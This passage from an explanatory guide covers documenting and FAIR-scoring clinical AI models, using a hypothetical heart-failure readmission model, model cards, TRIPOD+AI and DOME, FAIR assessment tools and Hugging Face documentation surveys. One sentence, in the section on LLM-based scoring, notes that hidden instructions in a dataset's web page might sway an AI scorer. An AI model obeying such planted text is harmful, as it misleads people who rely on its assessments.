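| keywords and the four lines inside it | Identify the disease by its SNOMED CT code, with a readable name |
| mlTask | States that the model separates two outcomes |
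| team:outcome | Links to the full definition of readmission |
| softwareRequirements | Names the library and version needed to run the model |
| trainedOn, testedOn | Link to the two parts of the dataset |
| evaluatedOn | Links to the admissions from the third hospital |
| team:result and the four lines inside it | Give the type of score, its value and the data behind it |

The prefix "team" marks the three terms that the team invented because the draft had no suitable field. Another program can read the number 0.71 but can't interpret "team:result" unless its developers look up the definition. The team should replace these terms when a shared schema offers equivalents. The full record would also include the AUROC of 0.78, the authors, the inputs with their codes and units, and the conditions of access.

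The analyst can now search without matching phrases. A program can find models with the SNOMED CT code for heart failure and an entry under evaluatedOn, then follow the links to the datasets to check that the third hospital supplied none of the training data. It can also exclude models with an AUROC below 0.70, provided it can interpret the team's term for the result.

### Recovering missing metadata automatically

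Most existing models have no such record, and their owners may never write one. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) tried to fill in missing fields for language models on Hugging Face. More than half of the licence fields were empty, as were more than half of the fields stating how developers had derived one model from another.

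SemFin uses a model's configuration file, which software reads to build the model before loading its weights. It combines the names of the settings in the file, without their values, with the tags on the model's page. Its classifiers, trained using a collection of 317,133 models, predict five metadata fields from these names and tags. SemFin identified the model type correctly 97.7% of the time and the task tag 91.3% of the time. It outperformed methods that copy information from related models by up to 31.4% in accuracy, and could make predictions for isolated models that those methods had to skip.

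The researchers then applied SemFin to 167,089 models with missing labels. This let them trace how one model was derived from another in 131,788 chains, up from 31,795. The share of licence patterns with a conflict rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%.

An accuracy of 91.3% is good enough to suggest a task tag to an owner uploading a model. But about one tag in eleven would be wrong, so a catalogue should mark predicted values as predictions. Licences need more caution, because the owner decides the licence. Even a very accurate prediction that a model has an MIT licence doesn't give a hospital permission to use it.

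SemFin would also be of little use for the readmission model, which isn't a language model and has no configuration file of this kind. No one could tell from the names of technical settings which hospitals supplied the patients or how the team defined readmission.

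## Writing the model card and the study report

The readmission team also has to describe its model in prose for human readers, in two documents. The model card is a short guide for anyone considering using the model, and the team revises it with every version. The study report is the scientific paper that describes how the team built and tested one version.

The model card and the study report help meet principle R1 (relevant attributes) by stating what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. They help meet R1.2 (provenance) only if they also explain where the data came from and what the team did to them.

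### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that any released model come with a document of one or two pages, divided into nine sections. Companies had been selling face recognition systems that worked badly for darker-skinned women, and the errors came to light only after the systems were in use. The card therefore reports performance separately for each group.

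**Model Details** covers the developer, date, version, model type, training method, licence and a contact address. **Intended Use** lists the uses and users the developers intended, and the uses they advise against. Mitchell and colleagues compare the list of discouraged uses to warning labels on food and toys.

The **Factors** section lists the groups of people, measuring instruments and surroundings that might change the model's performance. Developers state which factors could matter and which ones they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. The **Metrics** section gives the performance measures and the reasons for choosing them, any decision thresholds, and the method for estimating uncertainty.

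**Evaluation Data** names the test datasets and explains why the developers chose them and how they prepared them. **Training Data** should give the same details, but can give fewer if the data are confidential. **Quantitative Analyses** reports the results for each factor separately, then for groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older women.

**Ethical Considerations** covers sensitive data, possible harm and what the developers did to reduce it. **Caveats and Recommendations** is for everything else, such as groups missing from the test data.

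The paper's first worked example is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. It gives four error rates by age and sex, which show that the model wrongly labels older men as smiling far more often than other groups. The card also warns against using the model to judge emotions. The second example compares two versions of a model that scores comments for toxicity. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay", while the later one performed much more evenly across comments with and without such words. A card written for one version can therefore mislead users of another.

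The smile detector's card is weaker on provenance. Its training data entry lists only the dataset's name and the part used, which is enough only if the dataset has its own full record.

Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it. They doubted that standardisation could prevent misleading cards, at least in the near term, and recommended outside audits as well.

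### What ten cards left out

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with what ethicists and regulators want to know. They compiled 43 requirements for documenting a model from documentation frameworks, earlier studies of model cards, ten cards from Hugging Face and 26 guidelines on ethics and AI.

| Source | Requirements covered, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI | 34 |
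| FactSheets, IBM's framework for documenting AI systems | 24 |
| Original model card framework | 20 |
| Five cards that earlier studies had praised, taken together | 13 |
| Five cards of models trending in early 2025, taken together | 11 |

All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results. None explained how users could interpret the model's predictions or how a person could override them. Some cards mentioned possible bias, but not how the developers had looked for it or reduced it. The cards also did not describe where, how and when the developers had obtained and processed the training data, which is the core of R1.2. Puhlfürß and colleagues found this information missing from the three frameworks too, so a developer could follow one of them and still omit it.

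Ten cards are a small sample, and these describe general-purpose models for text, speech and images, so biomedical cards may differ. But other researchers had singled out half of them as good, so the typical card is probably no better. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers treat the card as marketing.

### TRIPOD+AI for prediction models

The study report has stricter rules because many journals require authors to follow a reporting standard. The standard for the readmission study is TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) present in *TRIPOD+AI statement* as the minimum to report in studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model. They started with 65 candidate items, surveyed researchers, clinicians, editors, patients and others in two rounds, and agreed on the final list at a meeting.

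The checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems. Some apply only to developing a model and others only to testing one. The readmission team did both, so all apply. The table shows the ones that matter most here, with approximate matches to the FAIR principles.

| Items | What the report must contain | Principle | In the readmission study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5a, 5b | Sources and dates of the data | R1.2 | Two hospitals, discharges from 2017 to 2022 |
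| 7, 11 | Data preparation and missing values | R1.2 | Unit conversions, and 1,920 missing blood pressures filled with the training median |
| 8a | The outcome and its time limit | R1 | Unplanned admission to either hospital, for any cause, within 30 days |
| 16, 20c | Differences between the development and evaluation data | R1 | How the third hospital's patients and definitions differ |
| 22 | Enough detail to run the model on new patients, and any limits on reuse | R1, R1.1 | The model's DOI and access terms |
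| 23a, 23b | Performance with confidence intervals, for key subgroups and, if examined, across hospitals | R1 | Separate AUROCs for the test set and the third hospital |

Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". The readmission model's AUROC depends on the hospital where the team measures it, so a paper that called the model "validated" and quoted only 0.78 would mislead staff at the fourth hospital.

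The TRIPOD+AI checklist covers what a study reports, not the study's quality. A team that tested its model on the same patients used to train it could satisfy the checklist by reporting this. Collins and colleagues refer readers to another tool, PROBAST, for judging whether a study's methods are likely to have biased its results. They also advise authors to use the checklist early in the writing and to acknowledge any item they cannot answer.

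### TRIPOD-LLM and DOME

Unlike a risk score, a language model can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in wording can alter the result. TRIPOD-LLM therefore has its own checklist, with 19 items and 50 subitems according to *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026). That study's completed checklist marks several items as only partly addressed and notes what is missing, which is more useful to a reader than ticks alone.

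Researchers must report how they designed and selected their prompts. If people labelled the data, the report must include the instructions with examples, the labellers' experience and how often they agreed with each other, as the checklist in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) shows. The checklist also covers settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

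Studies that use somebody else's model can often report little about its training. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) answers "N/A" to the item on architecture, training and alignment because it used existing models unchanged. The answer is legitimate, but it leaves R1.2 unmet for the model itself, and only the developer can supply the missing information.

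DOME comes from ELIXIR and covers supervised learning in biology, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Its four parts give it its name:

- **Data:** where the data came from and how the researchers divided them for training and testing.
- **Optimization:** the algorithm and its settings.
- **Model:** the architecture and whether the weights are available.
- **Evaluation:** the results and how they compare with earlier methods.

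Authors can publish their answers in the DOME Registry (Attafi, Clementel and colleagues, 2024, *DOME Registry*). Each public entry receives an identifier, and Bioregistry, a catalogue of identifier systems, lists a resolver that links the identifier to the entry. To build up the collection, ELIXIR's experts annotated a random selection from more than 4,000 published articles. Since 2024, the journal *GigaScience* has required an entry for papers on machine learning methods, according to Becker Medical Library.

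The registry also computes a score by dividing the number of valid answers by the number of questions. It counts "No" as unanswered, so a team that reports it has not released its weights scores no better than one that leaves the field blank. A vague answer can score as high as a precise one. Attafi and colleagues call the score preliminary, and it is not a grade for the model.

### Choosing a standard

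The journal's instructions come first. Where they leave a choice, the choice should depend more on what the study sets out to show than on which algorithm it uses.

| Purpose of the study | Standard |
|---|---|
| Develop or test a model of patients' risk or diagnosis | TRIPOD+AI |
| Use or test a language model in health care | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Develop a supervised model in biology, for example of protein function | DOME |
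| Measure the accuracy of an AI diagnostic test | STARD-AI |
| Apply AI to medical images | CLAIM |
| Try a decision aid in a clinic at an early stage | DECIDE-AI |
| Run a clinical trial | SPIRIT-AI for the protocol, CONSORT-AI for the results |
| Estimate value for money | CHEERS-AI |

A project may need several reporting guidelines over time. If the fourth hospital ran a trial of the readmission model, it would report the trial under CONSORT-AI, although the original paper followed TRIPOD+AI. The readmission team could add a DOME entry, but much of it would repeat the TRIPOD+AI report, so it is worth doing mainly if the journal asks for one.

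New standards keep appearing. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Kocak (2026) published REFINE, which covers medical studies of language models and other foundation models and overlaps with TRIPOD-LLM.

Software can help authors choose a reporting checklist and fill it in. *CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model tool that runs on an ordinary computer, so an unpublished manuscript can stay on that computer. The tool recommended the right checklist 90% of the time and completed individual items with 88% accuracy. At that rate, about six of TRIPOD+AI's 52 subitems would be wrong, so an author still has to check them all.

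### What 25 reporting standards cover

Akhmad and colleagues systematically compared the contents of these standards. They searched for general standards for medical AI published from 2016 to April 2026 and narrowed 19,770 records to 25 standards, including the original model card. They merged the standards' questions into one list of 134.

| Group | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 5 | Clinical problem, intended use |
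| Data collection and processing | 25 | Which patients qualified, missing data |
| Model development | 13 | Type of model, training, hardware |
| Technical validation | 14 | Performance overall and by subgroup |
| Functional validation | 30 | Safety and benefit in clinical use, costs |
| Operation and monitoring | 18 | Running and updating the model |
| Statements | 29 | Licence, code sharing, ethics approval, funding |

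The standards differ widely in coverage. Nineteen of the 25 cover general performance results, but only ten cover results by subgroup or cluster. Most of the questions on functional validation come from four standards for trials, early clinical use and economic studies.

The review also matched the list to the 2016 FAIR principles, and its count is inconsistent. The abstract and results put the number of principles addressed at 10 of 15, while the discussion and conclusion put it at nine. The running text names these nine:

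| Principle | Why the review counts it as addressed |
|---|---|
| F2, R1 | Complete answers amount to a rich, relevant description |
| I3 | The answers refer to other metadata |
| A1, A1.1 | Links to shared code and data presumably use open web protocols |
| A1.2 | Some questions cover security and whom to contact for access |
| A2 | The study's paper presumably has a DOI that outlasts the model |
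| R1.1 | Some questions cover the licence and restrictions |
| R1.2 | Authors describe the data processing and training |

Akhmad and colleagues explicitly leave out I2 and R1.3, because only one standard mentions clinical vocabularies such as SNOMED CT. The tenth principle must therefore be F1, F3, F4 or I1. F1 is the most likely, since the review already assumes that the paper has a DOI. The model still needs its own DOI, because the paper's DOI doesn't identify the model.

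Most of the addressed principles concern what a description contains, while the unaddressed ones, apart from R1.3, concern how software identifies, finds and reads it. Whether R1.3 is addressed depends on how it is interpreted. The review ties it to clinical vocabularies, but a team that follows TRIPOD+AI has arguably met a standard of its field.

An author can therefore complete every item on a checklist and still release a model with no identifier, catalogue entry or machine-readable record. The count of nine principles may overstate what that author's checklist covers, because it combines all 25 standards and two of the entries for access rest on assumptions about links and DOIs. *Calibrating CONSORT-AI with FAIR Principles to enhance reproducibility in AI-driven clinical trials* (2025) similarly concludes that medical AI reporting needs standardised metadata and clear licensing.

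The review's details deserve some caution because one person extracted the questions, and the review lists only two standards as covering decision thresholds, although the original model card and TRIPOD+AI both cover them. Such an error could change the count for a single question but not the main finding, because none of the checklists was designed to produce structured metadata.

### One source for prose and fields

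More structure alone would not solve this, because clinicians and software need different things. A clinician needs to know that the readmission model ignores returns to other hospitals and may therefore underestimate the risk for someone who lives near one. No standard field expresses this well, but a program needs information in separate fields.

If the team writes the model card and the metadata record separately, the two will eventually conflict, for example because somebody corrects an AUROC in one and forgets the other. Storing each fact once and generating both documents from that source is safer.

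In the DOME Registry, authors answer a guided questionnaire, which generates a JSON file, and the registry displays the answers as a readable page. But Attafi and colleagues acknowledge that software can't act on the entries without shared vocabularies and additional structured metadata. *FAIR principles for AI models*, by van Soest, van Essel and colleagues, demonstrates an open-source platform for FAIR reporting of models. Akhmad and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, hope to turn their 134 questions into a metadata schema.

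Akhmad and colleagues suggest that language models could also work in the opposite direction, extracting structured metadata from published papers. This would help document old models.

A small team doesn't need a platform. A short script can insert the values from the readmission team's JSON-LD record into a card template, while the team writes the warnings by hand and keeps them in the same file. The script produces a new card whenever a value changes, but someone still has to reread the warnings, because a sentence about a "small" drop in performance may no longer be true.

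### The readmission model's card

This shortened card for version 1.0 uses the nine sections of the original format. Its confidence intervals are based on an assumed readmission rate of 22% in each evaluation set.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1.0, gradient-boosted trees, MODEL-1.0. The full card gives the licence and a contact address |
| Intended use | Helps staff choose which adults need extra follow-up after treatment for heart failure. Staff can override the score. Not for refusing care or deciding when a patient goes home |
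| Factors | Hospital, age, sex and kidney function may affect performance. The team tested all four |
| Metrics | AUROC with 95% confidence intervals, and calibration. Each hospital sets its own threshold for follow-up |
| Evaluation data | 9,600 admissions from the two training hospitals, and 6,000 from a third hospital |
| Training data | 38,400 admissions to two hospitals, with discharges from 2017 to 2022. DATA-1.0 describes exclusions and cleaning |
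| Quantitative analyses | AUROC 0.78 (0.77 to 0.79) at the training hospitals and **0.71 (0.69 to 0.73) at the third hospital**. The full card adds results by age, sex and kidney function |
| Ethical considerations | The data are confidential patient records. A low score could lead staff to overlook someone who needs help |
| Caveats and recommendations | Returns to other hospitals count as no readmission. The team excluded 1,250 admissions that it could not link to a patient. Test the model locally before use |

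When the team discovers the faulty blood pressure conversion, it adds a warning to this card and writes a new one for version 1.1.

The drop to 0.71 belongs among the card's main results, where a new hospital will see it. The two confidence intervals are far apart, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Out of 100 pairs, each with one patient who was readmitted and one who was not, the model ranks 22 wrongly at the training hospitals and 29 at the third hospital, an increase of about a third.

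The fourth hospital should therefore plan for an AUROC of about 0.71, not an average of the two figures. But 0.71 comes from only one outside hospital, and the model could do better or worse at the fourth. The fourth hospital's analysts should check the study report for how the third hospital differed. If the third hospital's patients were older and sicker, and the fourth's are too, a similar result is likely.

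They should then run the model on their own past admissions, before any clinician sees a score. Besides the AUROC, they need to check calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match what happened. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have returned. If the risks are uniformly too high or too low, the analysts can rescale them, but this won't change how the model ranks patients. Improving the ranking would probably require better inputs or retraining on local data.

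Whether the local result is good enough depends on how the hospital uses the model. If nurses telephone patients with high scores, a wrong ranking leads to an unnecessary call or misses someone who still receives the usual care. The hospital should also compare the model with its present method of choosing whom to call. If nurses can already identify the patients who will return as well as the model does, the hospital has little reason to install it.

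## Checking how FAIR a released model is

The readmission team's model now has a DOI, a licence, a structured metadata record, a model card and a study report. Checking them against the FAIR principles is hard because some are vague. F2 requires rich metadata, for example, but includes no threshold for how much is enough. Assessors therefore divide each principle into indicators, which are statements that an object either satisfies or doesn't. They choose a test for each indicator and combine the results into a score.

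One indicator for F1 is that the data have a persistent identifier. *FAIRness and data quality assessment of urban air quality monitoring datasets* explains that F-UJI, a program that assesses datasets automatically, checks whether the identifier belongs to a recognised scheme, such as DOI, and leads to a landing page. A dataset that passes gets credit towards its total score.

### The maturity model

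The most widely shared list of indicators is the Research Data Alliance (RDA)'s *FAIR Data Maturity Model* (2020), which has 41 indicators. More than 200 experts from over 20 countries worked on it, according to Interoperable Europe's *RDA FAIR data maturity model*. The group split principle F1 into four indicators, assessing persistence and uniqueness separately for data and for metadata.

Each indicator has a priority of essential, important or useful. If an essential indicator is not met, FAIRness is practically impossible in most circumstances. Meeting an important one increases FAIRness substantially, and a useful one is nice to have.

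| Group | Essential | Important | Useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findable | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Accessible | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Interoperable | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Reusable | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 20 | 14 | 7 | 41 |

RDA classes no interoperability indicator as essential, which is odd because the 2016 principles prioritize use by software. RDA concedes that a dataset can therefore reach a high level with little interoperability. The group also admits that it could not fully understand some terms in the principles, such as "knowledge representation".

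The maturity model offers two ways to score. A team that wants to improve its data can rate its progress on each indicator from 1 (not yet considered) to 4 (fully implemented), with 0 for indicators that don't apply. A funder can instead mark each indicator as pass or fail and give each of the four groups of indicators a level from 0 to 5. Failing one essential indicator keeps its group at 0. The indicators may also suit algorithms and workflows, but the working group validated them only for data.

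### F-UJI and the FAIRshake rubric

F-UJI collects metadata from a dataset's landing page and from outside registries, then runs its tests. The maximum score has changed between versions. It was 22 points in *COVID-19-related research data availability and quality according to the FAIR principles* and 26 in a 2026 hospital study, so a score in points means little without the version number.

A model also has features that a program designed for datasets doesn't cover. FAIRshake hosts a rubric for machine learning models that combines F-UJI's automated tests with questions for a human assessor, and both count towards one overall score. The rubric's record lists 27 metrics. Using both makes sense because a program can check that a DOI works, but a person has to judge whether the training patients are adequately described. FAIR Cookbook's *FAIRshake tool* encourages users to question any score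 that seems wrong and examine the metric behind it.

### Indicators for biological models

Balaur and colleagues adapted the RDA indicators to simulation models, which they assessed both as single files and as archives containing everything needed to repeat a simulation. They replaced "data" with "model" in one copy of the list and with "archive" in another, which made 82 indicators. They then added an indicator to each copy for whether the metadata follow a machine-readable standard that other fields also use.

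The group also allowed half points. One model received 0.5 for the indicator on standardised provenance information because it provided this on its repository and journal pages but not in a separate file.

Some tests were easy to automate, such as checking whether a metadata file exists. If a repository applies one licence to everything it holds, as BioModels does, a program can fill in the licence indicators for every model there. Some answers also follow from others. For example, an archive with no references to other data can't have references that explain the relationship. The group's prototype leaves the remaining indicators to a person.

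The five models assessed did well on community formats and automatic access, because their repositories provide both. The models' main weakness was their metadata, which was scattered and incomplete.

### The registries that failed

*Assessing the FAIRness of Metabolic Bariatric Surgery Registries* (Torensma, Hany and colleagues, 2025) applied the 41 indicators to five European registries of weight-loss surgery. Every registry failed 38 indicators, and the assessors left the other three unscored. The registries failed mainly because their only metadata were data dictionaries in spreadsheets, which people could read but software could not interpret.

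This doesn't explain every failure. The RDA indicator for licence information accepts ordinary text, so a spreadsheet with a sentence about permitted use could have passed. The registries also had no persistent identifiers. The assessors had access only to the dictionaries they received by email, so they could score nothing else.

The result is weak evidence of how useful the registries are to the people who run them. Torensma and colleagues credit them with valuable insights into surgical outcomes and patient safety. But the team tried to combine the five datasets and could not. Variables with the same name could have different units or refer to different times, and none of the dictionaries used international codes. The low scores correctly indicated that researchers would have trouble using the data to compare countries.

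A high score doesn't guarantee easy access. *The Dataset Friction Framework* (Pidduck and Modigliani, 2026) describes two weather datasets that both scored 92% in F-UJI. Anyone can download one anonymously, but users of the other have to register, get an access token and wait in a queue.

### How much scores differ

People disagree even when they use the same indicators. In *Assessing the use of HL7 FHIR for implementing the FAIR guiding principles* (van Damme, Löbe and colleagues, 2024), two medical informaticians separately scored a dataset of emergency department visits, both as the original files and as a version in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. They disagreed on 10 of the 41 indicators for the original and 9 for the FHIR version. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51 for the original and 0.38 for the FHIR version. They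 settled seven of the 19 disagreements by discussion, and a third expert decided the other 12.

Programs can differ even more. In *AgentFAIR*, Chen and Pai (2026) compared five programs, including their own, on 50 geographic datasets and converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. The standard deviation among the programs' scores for the same dataset averaged 15.0 points and reached 30.3. One dataset on Zenodo scored 54.5 with one program, 74.4 with another and 100 with a third.

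*Enhancing PFAS data integrity* (Dong, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared F-UJI with manual scoring of datasets on PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants. The two scores typically differed by 38.7 percentage points, on a measure that gives extra weight to large differences. The gap was smaller for the hospital infection dataset in *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset* (Han, Shu and colleagues, 2026). Two of the paper's authors gave the dataset full marks on 13 of 15 indicators and half marks on the other two, or 93%, while F-UJI gave it 80%. The manual score may be higher because the authors were scoring their own work, but the two methods also use different scales.

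### Why they differ

One cause is that assessors interpret a principle differently. *Automatic transparency evaluation for open knowledge extraction systems* reports that three tools gave the same collection of COVID-19 data accessibility scores of 1, 0.4 and 0, where 1 is perfect. The tool that gave the perfect score uses only one accessibility test. Shared vocabularies are also hard to assess. Chen and Pai's tool counts the public registries that list a vocabulary, so one that a whole field uses can still score badly if no registry includes it.

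A program can also miss metadata that a person would find easily. Pidduck and Modigliani found from F-UJI's log that a German weather dataset scored 42% because its website had blocked the program as a suspected scraper. People could download the data easily. In Chen and Pai's comparison, F-UJI gave 10 of the 50 datasets 11.5 points or less, mostly because it couldn't resolve their identifiers, and another tool returned no score for 18. The readmission model could have a similar problem if the team restricts the files on Zenodo and the JSON-LD record is among them, because a program may then be able to read only the basic landing page. The team should publish a copy of the record where anyone can open it.

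The third cause is weighting. The RDA list has 12 indicators for accessibility and seven for findability, so a plain average gives accessibility much more influence. Van Damme and colleagues weighted essential indicators 3, important ones 2 and useful ones 1, for a maximum score of 95. The original emergency dataset scored 60 and the FHIR version 82, mainly because of better interoperability. The FHIR version reached 86% of the maximum despite scoring zero on all three licence indicators, one of them essential, so a dataset can score highly even when users can't tell whether they may use it.

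### Scores as a guide to improvement

Balaur and colleagues defend scoring as a way to track one object over time, but not as a way to compare different objects. They regard any score above 80% as high and think a perfect score is usually not worth pursuing. Using scores to track one object is sensible, because many of the causes of disagreement matter less when the same people use the same method before and after a change.

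The individual results are also more useful than the total. The hospital dataset's total from F-UJI differed from the one Han and colleagues gave it, but both assessments showed the same weakness, incomplete use of standard medical codes. Torensma and colleagues derived four steps from the indicators the registries failed: adding standard codes, depositing a public description, obtaining identifiers and defining the access conditions.

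Language models could make repeated checks cheaper. Chen and Pai's tool, which uses GPT-4o-mini, matched the majority view of three experts on 82% of 195 judgements and cost about five cents per dataset. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better. Chen and Pai have not tested whether instructions hidden in a dataset's web page could change the score.

### The readmission model, scored twice

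The next table gives scores for the hasty first release and for version 1.0 after all the later steps. Each principle gets 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Its weight comes from the highest priority RDA gives any of its indicators.

| Principle | Weight | First release | Version 1.0 with full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 3 | 0: a web address only | 1: a DOI |
| F2 | 3 | 0: a ten-line README | 1: purpose, patients and outcome |
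| F3 | 3 | 0: no identifier to include | 1: the DOI is in the record |
| F4 | 3 | 0.5: searchable on the code site only | 1: an entry in a public catalogue |
| A1 | 3 | 0.5: retrievable, but by an address that may change | 1: the DOI leads to the record |
| A1.1 | 3 | 1: the ordinary web | 1: the ordinary web |
| A1.2 | 1 | 1: the web allows logins if needed | 1: logins for restricted files |
| A2 | 3 | 0: the README disappears with the repository | 1: the record outlasts the files |
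| I1 | 2 | 0: free text | 1: JSON-LD |
| I2 | 2 | 0: no standard codes | 0.5: standard codes, but some need a paid licence |
| I3 | 2 | 0: no links | 1: labelled links to data, code and paper |
| R1 | 3 | 0: no test results or input units | 1: inputs, limits and both AUROC figures |
| R1.1 | 3 | 0: no licence | 1: clear terms for the weights and code |
| R1.2 | 2 | 0: no history | 1: sources, cleaning steps and settings |
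| R1.3 | 3 | 0: no reporting standard | 1: TRIPOD+AI |
| **Total** | **39** | **3 of 15** | **14.5 of 15** |

Another assessor might halve the score for I1 because the JSON-LD record includes three terms the team invented. That would reduce the total to 14.

Weighting hardly affects either release, because one fails almost everything and the other passes almost everything. It matters more for a release with one or two gaps. The table below adds two variants of version 1.0, one without a licence and one without standard codes or links.

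| Release | Equal weights | Weights of 3, 2 and 1 | Essential principles fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 20% | 18% | 1 of 10 |
| Version 1.0 | 97% | 97% | 10 of 10 |
| Version 1.0 without a licence | 90% | 90% | 9 of 10 |
| Version 1.0 without codes or links | 87% | 90% | 10 of 10 |

The variant without a licence scores higher with equal weights, and the two variants tie with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Under RDA's pass-or-fail method, the missing licence reduces the whole Reusable group to level 0, while the other variant's missing codes and links break no essential requirement. A careful hospital would probably agree with the RDA result, because its analysts can look up missing codes but need someone else's permission to use the model.

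### A high score for a bad model

Suppose the team had accidentally shuffled the readmission labels before training. The model would learn nothing useful, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. If the team reported that figure and documented everything else as before, the model would still score 14.5 out of 15.

Version 1.0 has a less extreme fault, the unconverted blood pressures, but it still scores 97% whether or not anyone has found them.

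Dong and colleagues found that FAIR scores were similarly a poor guide to quality in real data. They scored the PFAS datasets' quality by whether the data came with analytical methods, detection limits and quality controls. The correlation between the quality and FAIR scores was only 0.10, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their study covered datasets rather than models, but the readmission model's FAIR score likewise cannot replace the fourth hospital's own test.

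## How far published models fall short

Most published models resemble the readmission team's hasty first release more than the fully documented version 1.0. The evidence comes from surveys of model-sharing sites, audits of scientific papers and a few attempts to rerun published work.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

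| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they had trained a model far more often than how well it worked or where it failed. A topic analysis found performance figures in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, which would be about 4% of all model cards. Popular models had longer and fuller cards, but 61 of the top 100 had no section on limitations.

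These figures are a historical baseline, because Hugging Face now hosts about 40 times as many models as it did at the time of the survey. This kind of survey also counts sections without checking whether their contents are true.

Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, used nearly 80,000 human annotations to evaluate 500 Hugging Face models for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. About 80% lacked detailed information on the model, its training and its evaluation, and about 88% of the developers overstated performance in their model cards. A model's popularity did not reliably predict its performance.

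Developers can overstate a model's performance without being dishonest, because models often do worse on new data than in their developers' own tests. The 88% figure comes from sentiment analysis, which is far from medicine, so it may not apply to medical models. But it does show that a completed results field can be a poor guide to how well a model performs.

In the most recent large survey, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested whether software could extract models' documentation. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, such as its datasets, licence and linked code. They started with 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran a program that builds a bill of materials from each model's page and scores the bill's completeness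 out of 100.

The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. Even these scores overstate how well the models did, because they got about 28 of the points almost automatically. Every model got full marks for required fields such as a serial number, and almost every model got the same 40% for general metadata. The models averaged 19.5% on the part that draws on the model card.

| Information in the bill of materials | Share of 97,940 models |
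|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The program probably caused some of the gaps. It found no intended use or performance metric for any of the 97,940 models, although many cards contain both. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect the results. But a hospital's software would have the same difficulty extracting facts from prose, so the survey is better evidence of what software can find in the cards than of what developers wrote in them.

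In 2022, 17.4% of model cards had a limitations section, and in 2026, technical limitations were recorded for 16.7% of models. The samples and methods differ too much to establish a trend, but there is no sign of improvement in these figures. Limitations were recorded for 49.0% of models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, compared with 7.2% of models with neither.

### What developers of healthcare models release

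*Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025) surveys large models that developers can adapt to many medical tasks. The survey, updated to September 2026, covers 45 models, including five general-purpose ones that others build on.

| What the developers released | Models, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Complete weights | 42 |
| Weights behind an application or agreement | 19 |
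| Weights under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative | 16 |
| Weights with an approved licence and no gate | 15 |
| Complete training code | 11 |
| Complete training data | 2 |
| Everything the open-source definition for AI requires | 0 |

The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI requires the complete code for training and running the model, weights under approved terms, and a description of the training data detailed enough for an expert to build a comparable system. It does not require the data themselves, so a team with confidential patient records could in principle meet it. The closest candidate was HuatuoGPT-II, a Chinese medical language model whose developers published weights, code and data. However, its base models have separate terms, and Alkaeed and colleagues did not settle whether it met the definition.

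A model can fail this definition and still be FAIR, because FAIR allows controlled access and restrictive licences if the conditions are clear. But a developer who releases neither the training data nor a proper account of them also fails FAIR's provenance requirement, R1.2.

Licences can also prevent the reuse that a release is meant to allow. Four of the five models for analysing tissue slides have licences that forbid users to distribute adapted versions, so a hospital that adjusted one of these models to its own scanners could not share the improved version with another hospital. A model's declared licence may also leave out conditions that apply to the model it was built from. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B carries the permissive Apache-2.0 licence but is derived from a Llama model with extra conditions. The same problem appeared on a much larger scale in the licence audit of Hugging Face.

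Gated access inconveniences users. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) labelled 662 discussion threads about 38 general-purpose language and multimodal models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing came up 137 times, and documentation and tutorials 72 times. People who post there have already chosen a model, so the threads can't show how many others gave up on one because its model card was empty.

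The 45 healthcare models are well known, and each has a paper or a versioned card. Hospitals and university groups build many more small models, each for one disease, and most of the evidence about these comes from journal articles.

### Code and weights behind medical papers

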